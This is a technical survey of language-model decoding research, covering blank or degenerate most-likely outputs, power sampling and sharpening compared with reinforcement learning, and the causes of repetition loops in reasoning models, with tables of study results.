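Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed how to find the mode, the single most likely output, without checking every possible output. Adding a token lowers a text's probability because it multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Suppose the search has already found that a blank output has a probability of 1 in 5,000. It then extends one possible opening token by token. Once that partial text drops below 1 in 5,000, no completion of it can be more likely than the blank, so the search discards every text that starts that way and tries the next option. If it finds a complete text with a higher probability, that probability becomes the new threshold. When no partial text above the threshold is left to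 extend, the most likely complete text found so far must be the mode.

This method is called depth-first search with pruning. It is too slow for everyday use but practical for research, especially when a short, fairly probable output sets the pruning threshold early.

### How often the mode is blank

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find a model's most likely German translations of 2,169 English sentences. The most likely translation was blank for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. The most likely translations scored 2.1 BLEU, while a beam search that kept 10 partial translations scored 30.3 and never returned a blank. Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the blanks to the model, not the data.

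Yoshida and colleagues later ran the same kind of search on three larger models. LLaMA-7B is a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other developers trained to follow instructions. They gave all three models the same 1,000 instructions.

| Model | Task | Blank modes | Typical probability of a blank, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahlberg and Byrne's main model | English to German | 51.8% | – |
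| Stahlberg and Byrne's larger model | English to German | 25.8% | – |
| MarianMT | Chinese to English | 57.7% | 9 to 10 |
| GPT-2, tuned on short stories | Last sentence of a story | 28.7% | 40 to 50 |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 70.7% | 11 |
| Alpaca | Instructions | 16.0% | 1.8 |
| Guanaco | Instructions | 7.7% | 0.25 |

How often the mode is blank depends on more than the probability of a blank. The story model gave blanks about four times the probability that LLaMA did, but its modes were blank far less often. Its task was to add one short sentence, which leaves fewer options than most instructions do.

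The results for MarianMT fit the same explanation. The most likely translation was blank more often for longer Chinese sentences, even though the model gave blanks a slightly lower probability for those sentences. The number of good translations grows roughly exponentially with length, so the probability of a blank would have to shrink exponentially to stop blank modes from becoming more common, but it hardly shrank.

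Length matters only because longer texts usually leave more choices open. Alpaca's most likely output was the first 151 tokens of the preamble when the instruction was to recite the Declaration of Independence, but it was blank when the instruction was to write a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University. The paragraph could have been shorter than the recitation, but there are many ways to write it.

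These results support the claim that one bad output can be more likely than each of many good ones. They are weaker evidence that the bad output's probability came from noisy data. Yoshida and colleagues say that the story model's blank outputs must be a learning error, because the stories it was trained on were much cleaner than translation data. Alpaca and Guanaco learned to follow instructions from examples that always contained full responses, so their blank outputs are also hard to attribute to those examples.

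### Bad modes that are not blank

The clearest case of a distractor from the data is the tag "nooutput". It appears only 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, or about once in every 1,900, but it was the model's most likely response to 46 of the 1,000 instructions.

Guanaco's mode, its single most likely response, was sometimes just a phrase from the question. For a question about how to learn guitar, the mode was "guitar". LLaMA's mode often repeated the instruction, in one case a family's message about keeping the cats away from a new puppy. LLaMA's good modes were mostly short answers to factual questions, such as "Gmail" for the name of Google's email service.

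None of these modes was an endless loop like GPT-2's unicorn story. Yoshida's thesis suggests that loops trap beam search because each repetition makes the next more likely, but that the finished text is not very likely as a whole because each repetition also makes the end token less likely. Noise in the data therefore explains blanks and copies better than it explains loops.

### Searching among outputs of the right kind

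If a few distractors are more probable than the good outputs, a search that excludes the distractors should find something good. Yoshida and colleagues proposed searching for the most probable output with a given property, starting with length. The risk was that ruling out blank outputs would only reveal another kind of bad output, perhaps one word repeated until the text was long enough.

For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, MarianMT's most probable translations were as follows.

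| Required length | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (blank) | −7.91 |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The blank is about five times as probable as the 12-token translation, but the translation is fine. The thesis lists ten more randomly chosen sentences whose most probable translation is blank. The most probable 12-token translation was grammatical for eight of them. For the story model, Yoshida checked ten random stories at three lengths each, and all 30 endings were grammatical and fitted the story.

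Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens because the search becomes much slower once an empty output can no longer serve as the score that candidates must beat. Stahlberg and Byrne had completed the search for longer translations on about half of their test set. On that half, beam search scored 37.0 BLEU, while the most probable translations with no length requirement scored 27.2. When they required the same length as the beam search output, the most probable translations also scored 37.0, and with the length of the human translation they scored 37.9. With only a minimum length, many outputs were still far too short.

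I take this as fairly strong support for the repair, at least in translation, because the most probable output of the right length was as good as the one beam search found.

### Steering a beam search with a classifier

Exact search cannot handle long answers or vague requirements such as "responds to the question". For these, Yoshida and colleagues add a classifier to beam search. The classifier looks at a partial text and estimates the chance that the finished text will have the desired property. The search then ranks partial texts by

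log p(text so far) + log P(property | text so far)

Suppose one partial text has a probability of 0.02 and a 5% chance of ending well, and another has a probability of 0.005 and a 60% chance of ending well. Ordinary beam search ranks the first higher. The guided version multiplies each text's probability by its chance of ending well, which gives 0.001 and 0.003, so it ranks the second higher.

They tested this on LLaMA-7B without training the model further. To train the classifier, they generated 14,000 outputs and used a reward model to label each as acceptable or not. They then compared guided and ordinary beam search on 248 new instructions.

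| Judge | Guided search better | Tie | Ordinary beam search better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| The reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

On instructions where ordinary beam search produced some text, the reward model still scored the guided output higher 59.9% of the time and lower 19% of the time, so the gain did not come only from avoiding blanks.

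Given an instruction to provide different ways to brew coffee, ordinary beam search produced only the sentence "Here is a list of different ways to brew coffee". Guided search produced a list, but all five items were variations on pouring water at different temperatures over ground or instant coffee. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the guided outputs are often repetitive and suggest that the reward model did not penalize repetition.

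The reward model also makes the result harder to interpret because it scores overall quality. The classifier may have steered the search toward better answers in general as well as away from degenerate ones. Yoshida and colleagues call the experiment suggestive for this reason. The experiment shows that a beam search can find decent answers in a base model, but it doesn't show that the most probable non-degenerate answer is good.

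### How far the repair goes

Fixing the length worked for translations and stories because blanks were their only common bad mode, but LLaMA had several kinds. When Yoshida blocked blank outputs, 17.2% of LLaMA's modes were the same typesetting command, which closes a block of code. One could block that too, but there may be many more such strings, and some are occasionally the right answer. Banning repetition of the prompt would interfere with proofreading, and banning refusals would also remove the necessary ones.

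Dividing a text's log-probability by its length is a common remedy for short outputs, but it does nothing to rule out a copy of the original sentence, which is already about as long as a good translation.

The models also all date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the exact search on newer models. Blank modes were much rarer in Alpaca and Guanaco than in LLaMA, so they may be rare in current chat models. A stock refusal is a more likely mode there, and the 1% example is a reason to check for refusals before using any method that looks for the single most likely answer.

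## The case for favoring likely answers

Searching for the most likely translation or story often yields empty output, a copy of the input or repeated text. But when a base model writes many solutions to one math problem, those it assigns higher probability tend to be correct more often. Shifting probability toward them, which researchers call sharpening, can therefore make a single sampled answer more accurate without further training or any way to check answers.

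*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) makes the best-known case for favoring likely answers. Karan and Du reported that a base model sampled in the right way nearly matches the same model after reinforcement learning on math problems. Critics dispute how robust the result is and what explains it.

### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one:

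π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

The sum runs over every possible answer y. At α = 1, the probabilities don't change. At α = 2, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α sharpens each next-token choice separately, so it differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose an answer starts with token A (probability 0.4) or token B (0.6). A has one continuation and B has six equally likely ones, so the answer starting with A has a probability of 0.4 and each answer starting with B has a probability of 0.1.

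With α = 2, per-token sharpening weights A by 0.4² against 0.6² and gives it a probability of about 31%. Whole-sequence sharpening weights A by 0.4² against 6 × 0.1², or 0.16 against 0.06, and gives it about 73%.

| α | Chance of A, each token sharpened | Chance of A, whole answers sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 73% |
| 4 | 16% | 98% |
| Without limit | 0% | 100% |

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that the two methods differ only by one factor per token. The power distribution multiplies each token's sharpened probability by the sum of p(continuation)^α over all possible continuations. For A this factor is 1, and for B it is six times (1/6)², or 1/6. A token therefore loses probability if the model is unsure how to continue after it. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, where one plausible but wrong step can leave a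 model with no good way to finish.

As α grows without limit, the power distribution puts all its probability on the mode. Sharpening at that extreme produces the bad modes described in the previous section, but its advocates stop well short of that limit. Karan and Du got their best math results at α = 4, and accuracy was fairly stable from α = 2 upward.

### How the sampler works

Drawing directly from the power distribution would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, which is infeasible. Karan and Du instead use Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts.

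1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm keeps either the new text or the old one, by the rule below.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

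The chance of replacing the old text x with the new text x′ is the smaller of 1 and

[p(x′) / p(x)]^α × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The second fraction stops a text from winning merely because the model proposes it often.

In the example with A and B, suppose α = 2 and each proposal rewrites the whole answer by plain sampling. If the current answer starts with B and the proposal is the A answer, the formula gives (0.4/0.1)² × (0.1/0.4) = 4, so the algorithm always accepts the proposal. In the other direction, the formula gives 1/4, so the algorithm accepts a quarter of the time. Over many steps, the chain spends 73% of its time on A, which is the correct share.

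This rewriting takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du estimate that a typical 679-token math answer requires generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the multiplier grows with length. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports 9 minutes per problem on one H100 graphics processor with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and 115 minutes with a limit of 8,192. Ji and colleagues instead estimate the look-ahead factor from a few sampled continuations of each promising token, which cuts the delay more than tenfold.

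### How it compares with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their sampler with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each training problem, checks them automatically, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They ran the GRPO training on competition math problems and tested both methods on MATH500 (500 more such problems), HumanEval (164 Python programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

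| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
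| | GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on math and beat it on code, which the GRPO runs had not trained on. Its huge lead on code for Phi-3.5-mini is mostly due to a poor training run, since GRPO left that model worse at code than before.

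A low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. On MATH500, it gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 19 of the 25 points that power sampling added.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran Karan and Du's sampler on five models and averaged at least eight runs per test. It scored 2.2 to 5.1 points higher than sampling at a low temperature on MATH500, but on GPQA it did better for only one of the five models. Karan and Du's sampler chooses where to rewrite uniformly at random. Zhou and colleagues changed it to choose more often the positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, because these are more likely to be real decisions, such as which proof method to use. The new version did better than the original in all 20 combinations of model and test, though often by less than a point.

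### Does reinforcement learning mainly sharpen?

If sharpening a base model gives nearly the same accuracy as reinforcement learning, perhaps reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model. Karan and Du found some support for this when they computed how probable different answers were under the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO model's answers clustered where the base model's probability per token was highest.

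Other evidence comes from giving models many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a hard high-school math competition. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025 and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Training with rewards unrelated to correctness can also improve Qwen models at math, which is easier to explain if the training brings out an existing ability.

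But Zhang, Lu and colleagues fell well short when they tried to reproduce the gain with power sampling. They used α = 4, a limit of 8,192 tokens, and three base models with GRPO-trained counterparts.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
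| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and showed no consistent gain on AIME. It also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

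The setup makes power sampling look somewhat weaker than it did in Karan and Du's tests. The "ordinary sampling" baseline already used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, which gave it some of the benefit of sharpening. The sampler also had the same number of rewrites as before, though answers could be almost three times as long. The stricter baseline does not explain the whole difference, because Karan and Du's sampler still recovered 61% of the GRPO gain on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B when measured from the low-temperature baseline.

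Zhang, Lu and colleagues also looked for the part of the gain that power sampling missed. They let the base model write, but whenever its top choice for the next token differed from the GRPO model's, they inserted the GRPO model's choice. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. All of these answers began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word and then continue alone recovered 35% of the gain.

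These results are evidence against the simplest version of the sharpening view. Lowering the temperature never changes which token ranks first, so it cannot turn the base model's top choice into the GRPO model's. Sharpening whole answers can change the top token, as it does for token A in the earlier example, but power sampling did not reproduce the gain. Using the base model's top choice at those positions instead of sampling was not enough either. With the same opening, it gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the GRPO model's choice.

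Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that reinforcement learning taught the model new ways to reason. The base model still wrote 96% of the tokens, and 256 attempts cannot show everything it can write.

### Training a model to match the power distribution

Power sampling might fail because the power distribution is a poor target, or because the sampler never reaches it. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that existing samplers do not reach it. They found that at α = 4, Karan and Du's method acts almost like a hill climber, accepting a rewrite mainly when it is more probable than the text it would replace.

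They found a similar problem with Power-SMC, a faster sampler that extends 64 partial answers in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. Within 64 tokens, the weights became so uneven that only about eight of the 64 answers still had much weight. A much simpler method did nearly as well. It generated 16 answers at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and duplicated them.

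Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself, the power distribution, by training models to match it. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from a base model p, the optimum is proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where r is the reward. If the reward is β(α − 1) log p(x), the optimum is proportional to p(x)^α, which is the power distribution. So they rewarded each answer for being probable under the base model and raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4.

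| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH500 / GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 / GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 / GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% / 31.4% | 75.4% / 35.1% | 41.7% / 29.4% |
| Keep and copy the most probable | 70.0% / 29.7% | 76.9% / 32.6% | 45.6% / 26.5% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% / 31.9% | 76.9% / 35.8% | 46.6% / 28.0% |
| Trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% / 41.0% | 43.6% / 29.2% |

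Training gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but did little for Phi-3.5-mini. The Qwen base model collapsed into answers that were far too short. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers work because they pick out likely answers, and that they avoid the power distribution's bias toward short answers because they fail to reach that distribution.

It is also possible to favor likely answers without any training, by sampling several and selecting one. Picking the most probable of 16 low-temperature answers from the Qwen base model gave 62.6% on MATH500, slightly below the accuracy of a single such answer. Picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token gave 67.2%.

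In the same month, *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains from training toward the power distribution. In this method, the model being trained writes 16 answers to each question, and a frozen copy of the original model determines how much each answer counts in the update. Sampled at temperature 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 50.3% to 73.3% on MATH500, and Qwen3-8B-Base from 65.5% to 78.3%. The gains were smaller at temperature 0.25, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 70.1% to 78.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only about three points.

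Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, the method also scored 3.8 points above GRPO on MATH500, with the same number of training steps and no reference answers. The GRPO run was very small, at 600 groups of answers. In 39% of the groups, every answer received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they handle length differently. When an answer finishes early, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues keep lowering its weight at the average rate of the unfinished answers. This removes the advantage of stopping early, but it also means they did not train on the exact power distribution. Their models may also have ended up less sharp than the target. In a separate run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they aimed for α = 4 but measured an exponent of about 2 in the next-token probabilities of the trained model's own answers. Their success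 is therefore better evidence for moderate sharpening with a length correction than for the power distribution itself.

### Where sharpening helps and where it harms

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derived an exact rule for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. If P is the chance that a sample from the power distribution is correct, then

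dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones, both averaged under the current power distribution. A little more sharpening helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. As α grows without limit, δ approaches the gap between the single most probable correct answer and the single most probable incorrect one, so in the end only those two matter.

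Three invented tasks show how differently this can turn out.

- In a short calculation, the correct answer has a probability of 30%, and 70 wrong answers have 1% each.
- In a problem with a common mistake, ten correct solutions have 4% each, one wrong solution has 5%, and 550 other wrong solutions have 0.1% each.
- In a request for a story, 1,000 good stories share 99% equally, and a blank has 1%.

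| Chance of a good output | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 16 | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short calculation | 30% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% | good |
| Problem with a common mistake | 40% | 84% | 80% | 22% | bad |
| Story | 99% | 91% | 9% | under 1% | bad |

Sharpening works best on the calculation, because the errors are spread over many answers while the correct answer has a single form. The story is the opposite case, since good stories can take many forms and the blank has only one. The problem with a common mistake has both scattered and concentrated errors. Moderate sharpening removes the scattered ones, but stronger sharpening then makes the common mistake more likely.

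The case for likely answers can be compatible with the other two views. If people avoid the most predictable words, sharpening makes a story duller but doesn't necessarily make a calculation wrong. If noisy data give a blank or a stock phrase too much probability, moderate sharpening may still be safe as long as the good outputs are not too varied. The case for likely answers is also consistent with the likelihood trap in people's ratings of generated text.

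However, the contrast between checkable and open-ended tasks is only a rough guide. Karan and Du also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests on which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's replies with its own. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 8.6, while a low temperature reduced it to 5.3. But the test grades only one reply per request, so it would not detect whether a model gave everyone nearly the same reply.

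Favoring likely answers can also hurt performance on checkable tasks. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) had models answer each question eight times and chose the most common answer. Switching from ordinary sampling to power sampling with α = 4 lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points.

Sharpening can make a vote among samples less accurate even when it makes each sample more accurate. Suppose three solutions with a probability of 15% each lead to the correct answer, one with 25% leads to a wrong answer, and the remaining 30% is spread thinly over other errors. With α = 2, the probability of the correct answer rises from 45% to 52%, but that of the wrong answer rises from 25% to 48%. The correct answer's lead shrinks from 20 points to 4, so a vote among eight samples will pick the wrong answer more often than it would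 without sharpening.

No single α suits every problem, even within one test. On 20 MATH500 problems, Xiao and colleagues found that one needed α = 16 for its best accuracy, while another reached 100% at α = 2. Using α = 4 for all of them lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points compared with the best tested value for each problem, although picking the best value afterward exaggerates the gap if the measurements are noisy. Their method adjusts α for each question, raising it when the answers that agree with each other are also more probable. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at α = 4. It also ends with a majority vote, which may account for some of the improvement.

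### An experiment across task types

These studies mostly test math, code and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show where sharpening starts to do harm. A direct test would vary α from 1 to about 16 for one base model, on tasks with increasing numbers of acceptable outputs, from arithmetic and competition math to translation, summaries and stories. Automatic checks could grade the math tasks, and human raters could grade the rest. Training a separate copy of the model for each value of α, as Talwar and colleagues did, would avoid mistaking a sampler's failure for an effect of sharpening.

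The experiment should also separate whether an answer can be checked from whether it has few correct forms, since the two usually go together. "Write a sentence of exactly twelve words" is easy to check but has an enormous number of correct answers. If sharpening harms performance on that task as early as it does on stories, the number of good outputs matters more than whether they can be checked.

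Running every condition twice, once unchanged and once with blanks excluded and length held fixed, would help separate the other two explanations. If the harm disappears in the second version, distractors such as blanks caused it. If raters still prefer the less sharpened stories at equal length, and loops don't explain the preference, the most likely text is itself a poor target. The experiment could also test the rule from Xiao and colleagues on the tasks with right and wrong answers. Under that rule, accuracy should peak at a value of α where correct and incorrect answers have the same average log-probability.

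## Would a better-trained model still get stuck in loops?

If loops like GPT-2's come from errors in learning, better training should remove them. There is good evidence that such errors cause some loops, but a model that matched its training data perfectly could still loop, either because the data contain repetition or because the decoder always takes the most likely step.

### How often reasoning models loop

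Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), every model looped on some problems.

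| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

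Distillation trains one model, the student, on responses written by another, the teacher. A student that copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often. But the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

The same student also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest and 13% of those to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models were exceptions and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about how they would present it, so a difficult step is unlikely to have caused those loops.

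### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher would make progress. Now suppose the student cannot tell which of five steps is correct, and each is correct in a fifth of similar situations. Maximum likelihood training fits the teacher's average probabilities across those situations, so the student gives each step 0.7/5 = 0.14 and restating the fact 0.3. Greedy decoding from the student restates the fact, and if the situation looks the same afterward, it does so again.

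Pipis and colleagues prove the general version. If the easy action has probability p and the learner cannot tell n hard actions apart, its best strategy is to give p to the easy action and (1 − p)/n to each hard one. The easy action then ranks first when n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which requires at least 3 hard actions when p = 0.3 and at least 20 when p = 0.05.

This is similar to how a blank becomes the most likely translation, since the probability of a good outcome is split among many options. But a sentence can have many good translations, while here only one step is right, and a better learner would give it the full 0.7.

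To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find its way through a star graph. The graph has a central node with five branches, and each branch is a chain of nodes that ends in a leaf. The input lists the connections in random order. It also names a start node, which leads to the center, and a goal, which is one of the leaves. In the training walks, each move goes one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 or returns to the start with probability 0.3. The center is the only node with more than one way forward, so the model has to work out there which branch ends at the goal.

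With long branches, the model did not learn which branch to take, and under greedy decoding it kept moving back and forth between the start and the center. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter branches, it learned which one to take and the loops disappeared.

A real student model shows a similar pattern. On one AIME problem about pairing letters, the smaller OpenThinker3 model kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut off its text just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. Using GPT-5 as a judge, they found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

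### When the same error comes back

Small errors can also cause loops, even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the star graph, the training walks choose among the five branches at random, follow the chosen branch to its end, and return to the center if the leaf is not the goal. Each branch should therefore have probability 0.2 at every visit to the center. The trained model's probabilities were close to this, but its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding often explored one wrong branch over and over. It reached the goal 44% of the time.

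The model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model's previous choices are not the whole explanation.

Pipis and colleagues count this as a learning error too, but a perfect learner would not necessarily do better. It would give each of the five branches a probability of exactly 0.2 on every visit. If the decoder breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first token in the vocabulary, the model will choose the same branch every time and reach the goal in only 20% of cases. As with the biased coin, greedy decoding removes the randomness that makes the training walks vary.

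Changing the training data did stop these loops. Pipis and colleagues altered the training walks so that each branch lost 0.1 of its probability after the walk visited it. A model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Learning from a teacher that tries something new after a failure may therefore do more to prevent this kind of loop than copying a teacher that doesn't more exactly.

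### Why repetition raises its own probability

Once a loop has started, each repetition tends to make the next more likely. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by replacing one in 1,000 training walks with a walk that only moved between the start and the center. The resulting model's probability of going back to the start rose toward 1 as a loop continued, which didn't happen without those walks in the training data.

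A perfect learner would show the same rise. An ordinary walk returns from the center to the start with probability 0.3, and a looping walk always does. Counting only the choices at the center, the probability that an ordinary walk returns six times in a row is 0.3⁶, or about one in 1,400. Looping walks make up one in 1,000, so after six returns the walk is more likely than not a looping one, and the probability of a seventh return is about 71%. After ten returns, the probability of another is over 99%.

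A model's growing confidence that a loop will continue can accurately reflect training data that contain a few loops. A perfect model would seldom begin to loop, because moving forward is its most likely choice from the start. A model that has failed to learn the hard step begins to repeat itself, then continues because it has correctly learned that repetitive text tends to keep repeating.

Better models can also get stuck in loops if they start from repetitive text. On another AIME problem, Pipis and colleagues cut off the student's response after it had repeated itself many times and let the teacher continue. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped. When the teacher continued from an earlier point in the same response, it found the mistake and solved the problem every time.

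The decoder can also make escape impossible. Suppose a loop is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.99. Plain sampling has an 18% chance of leaving the loop during each repetition. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 cannot leave, because it keeps only the most probable token at each step. Chen and Wang tested this on eleven models by feeding them passages repeated up to 200 times. During the last ten repetitions, escape was impossible for between 71% and 100% of the passages with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and for none with plain sampling.

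Penalizing repeated text can let a model escape a loop, but it can also reduce accuracy. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a sampling rule that penalizes a token more the longer the repeated passage it would extend, lowered accuracy on two math tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Removing a model's capacity to repeat is risky too. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the internal features that drive endless repetition in Qwen3-8B also support ordinary, useful repetition.

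### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

Raising the temperature ends most loops because the model sometimes takes a less likely step. In the example with five indistinguishable steps, greedy decoding always restates the fact. Sampling at temperature 1 picks one of the five 70% of the time, but each still has a probability of only 0.14.

Imperfect learning makes the answers longer. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on walks that take the correct branch with probability 0.5 at each visit to the center and otherwise explore a wrong one. If nothing else interrupts the walk, a perfect learner needs two visits on average to choose correctly, while a model that gives the correct branch a probability of 0.14 needs about seven. The trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The trained model reached the goal within the token limit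 in 72% of cases, while the perfect learner almost always did.

When all branches were equally good, the model's errors were small and sampling corrected nearly all of the problem. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 29.6 steps, about the same as a perfect learner's 29.9. Real student models behave more like the first case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models mostly stop looping but still write much longer responses than their teacher.

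### Loops that size does not remove

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, dispute that larger models loop less. They built 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and tested 32 models or model settings on them. They found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation, and concluded that the way models generate text causes loops, rather than limited capacity.

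Their results look different when one separates repeated statements from repeated digits.

| Model | Repeated statements | Repeated digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
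| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0.3% | 4.4% | 4.7% |

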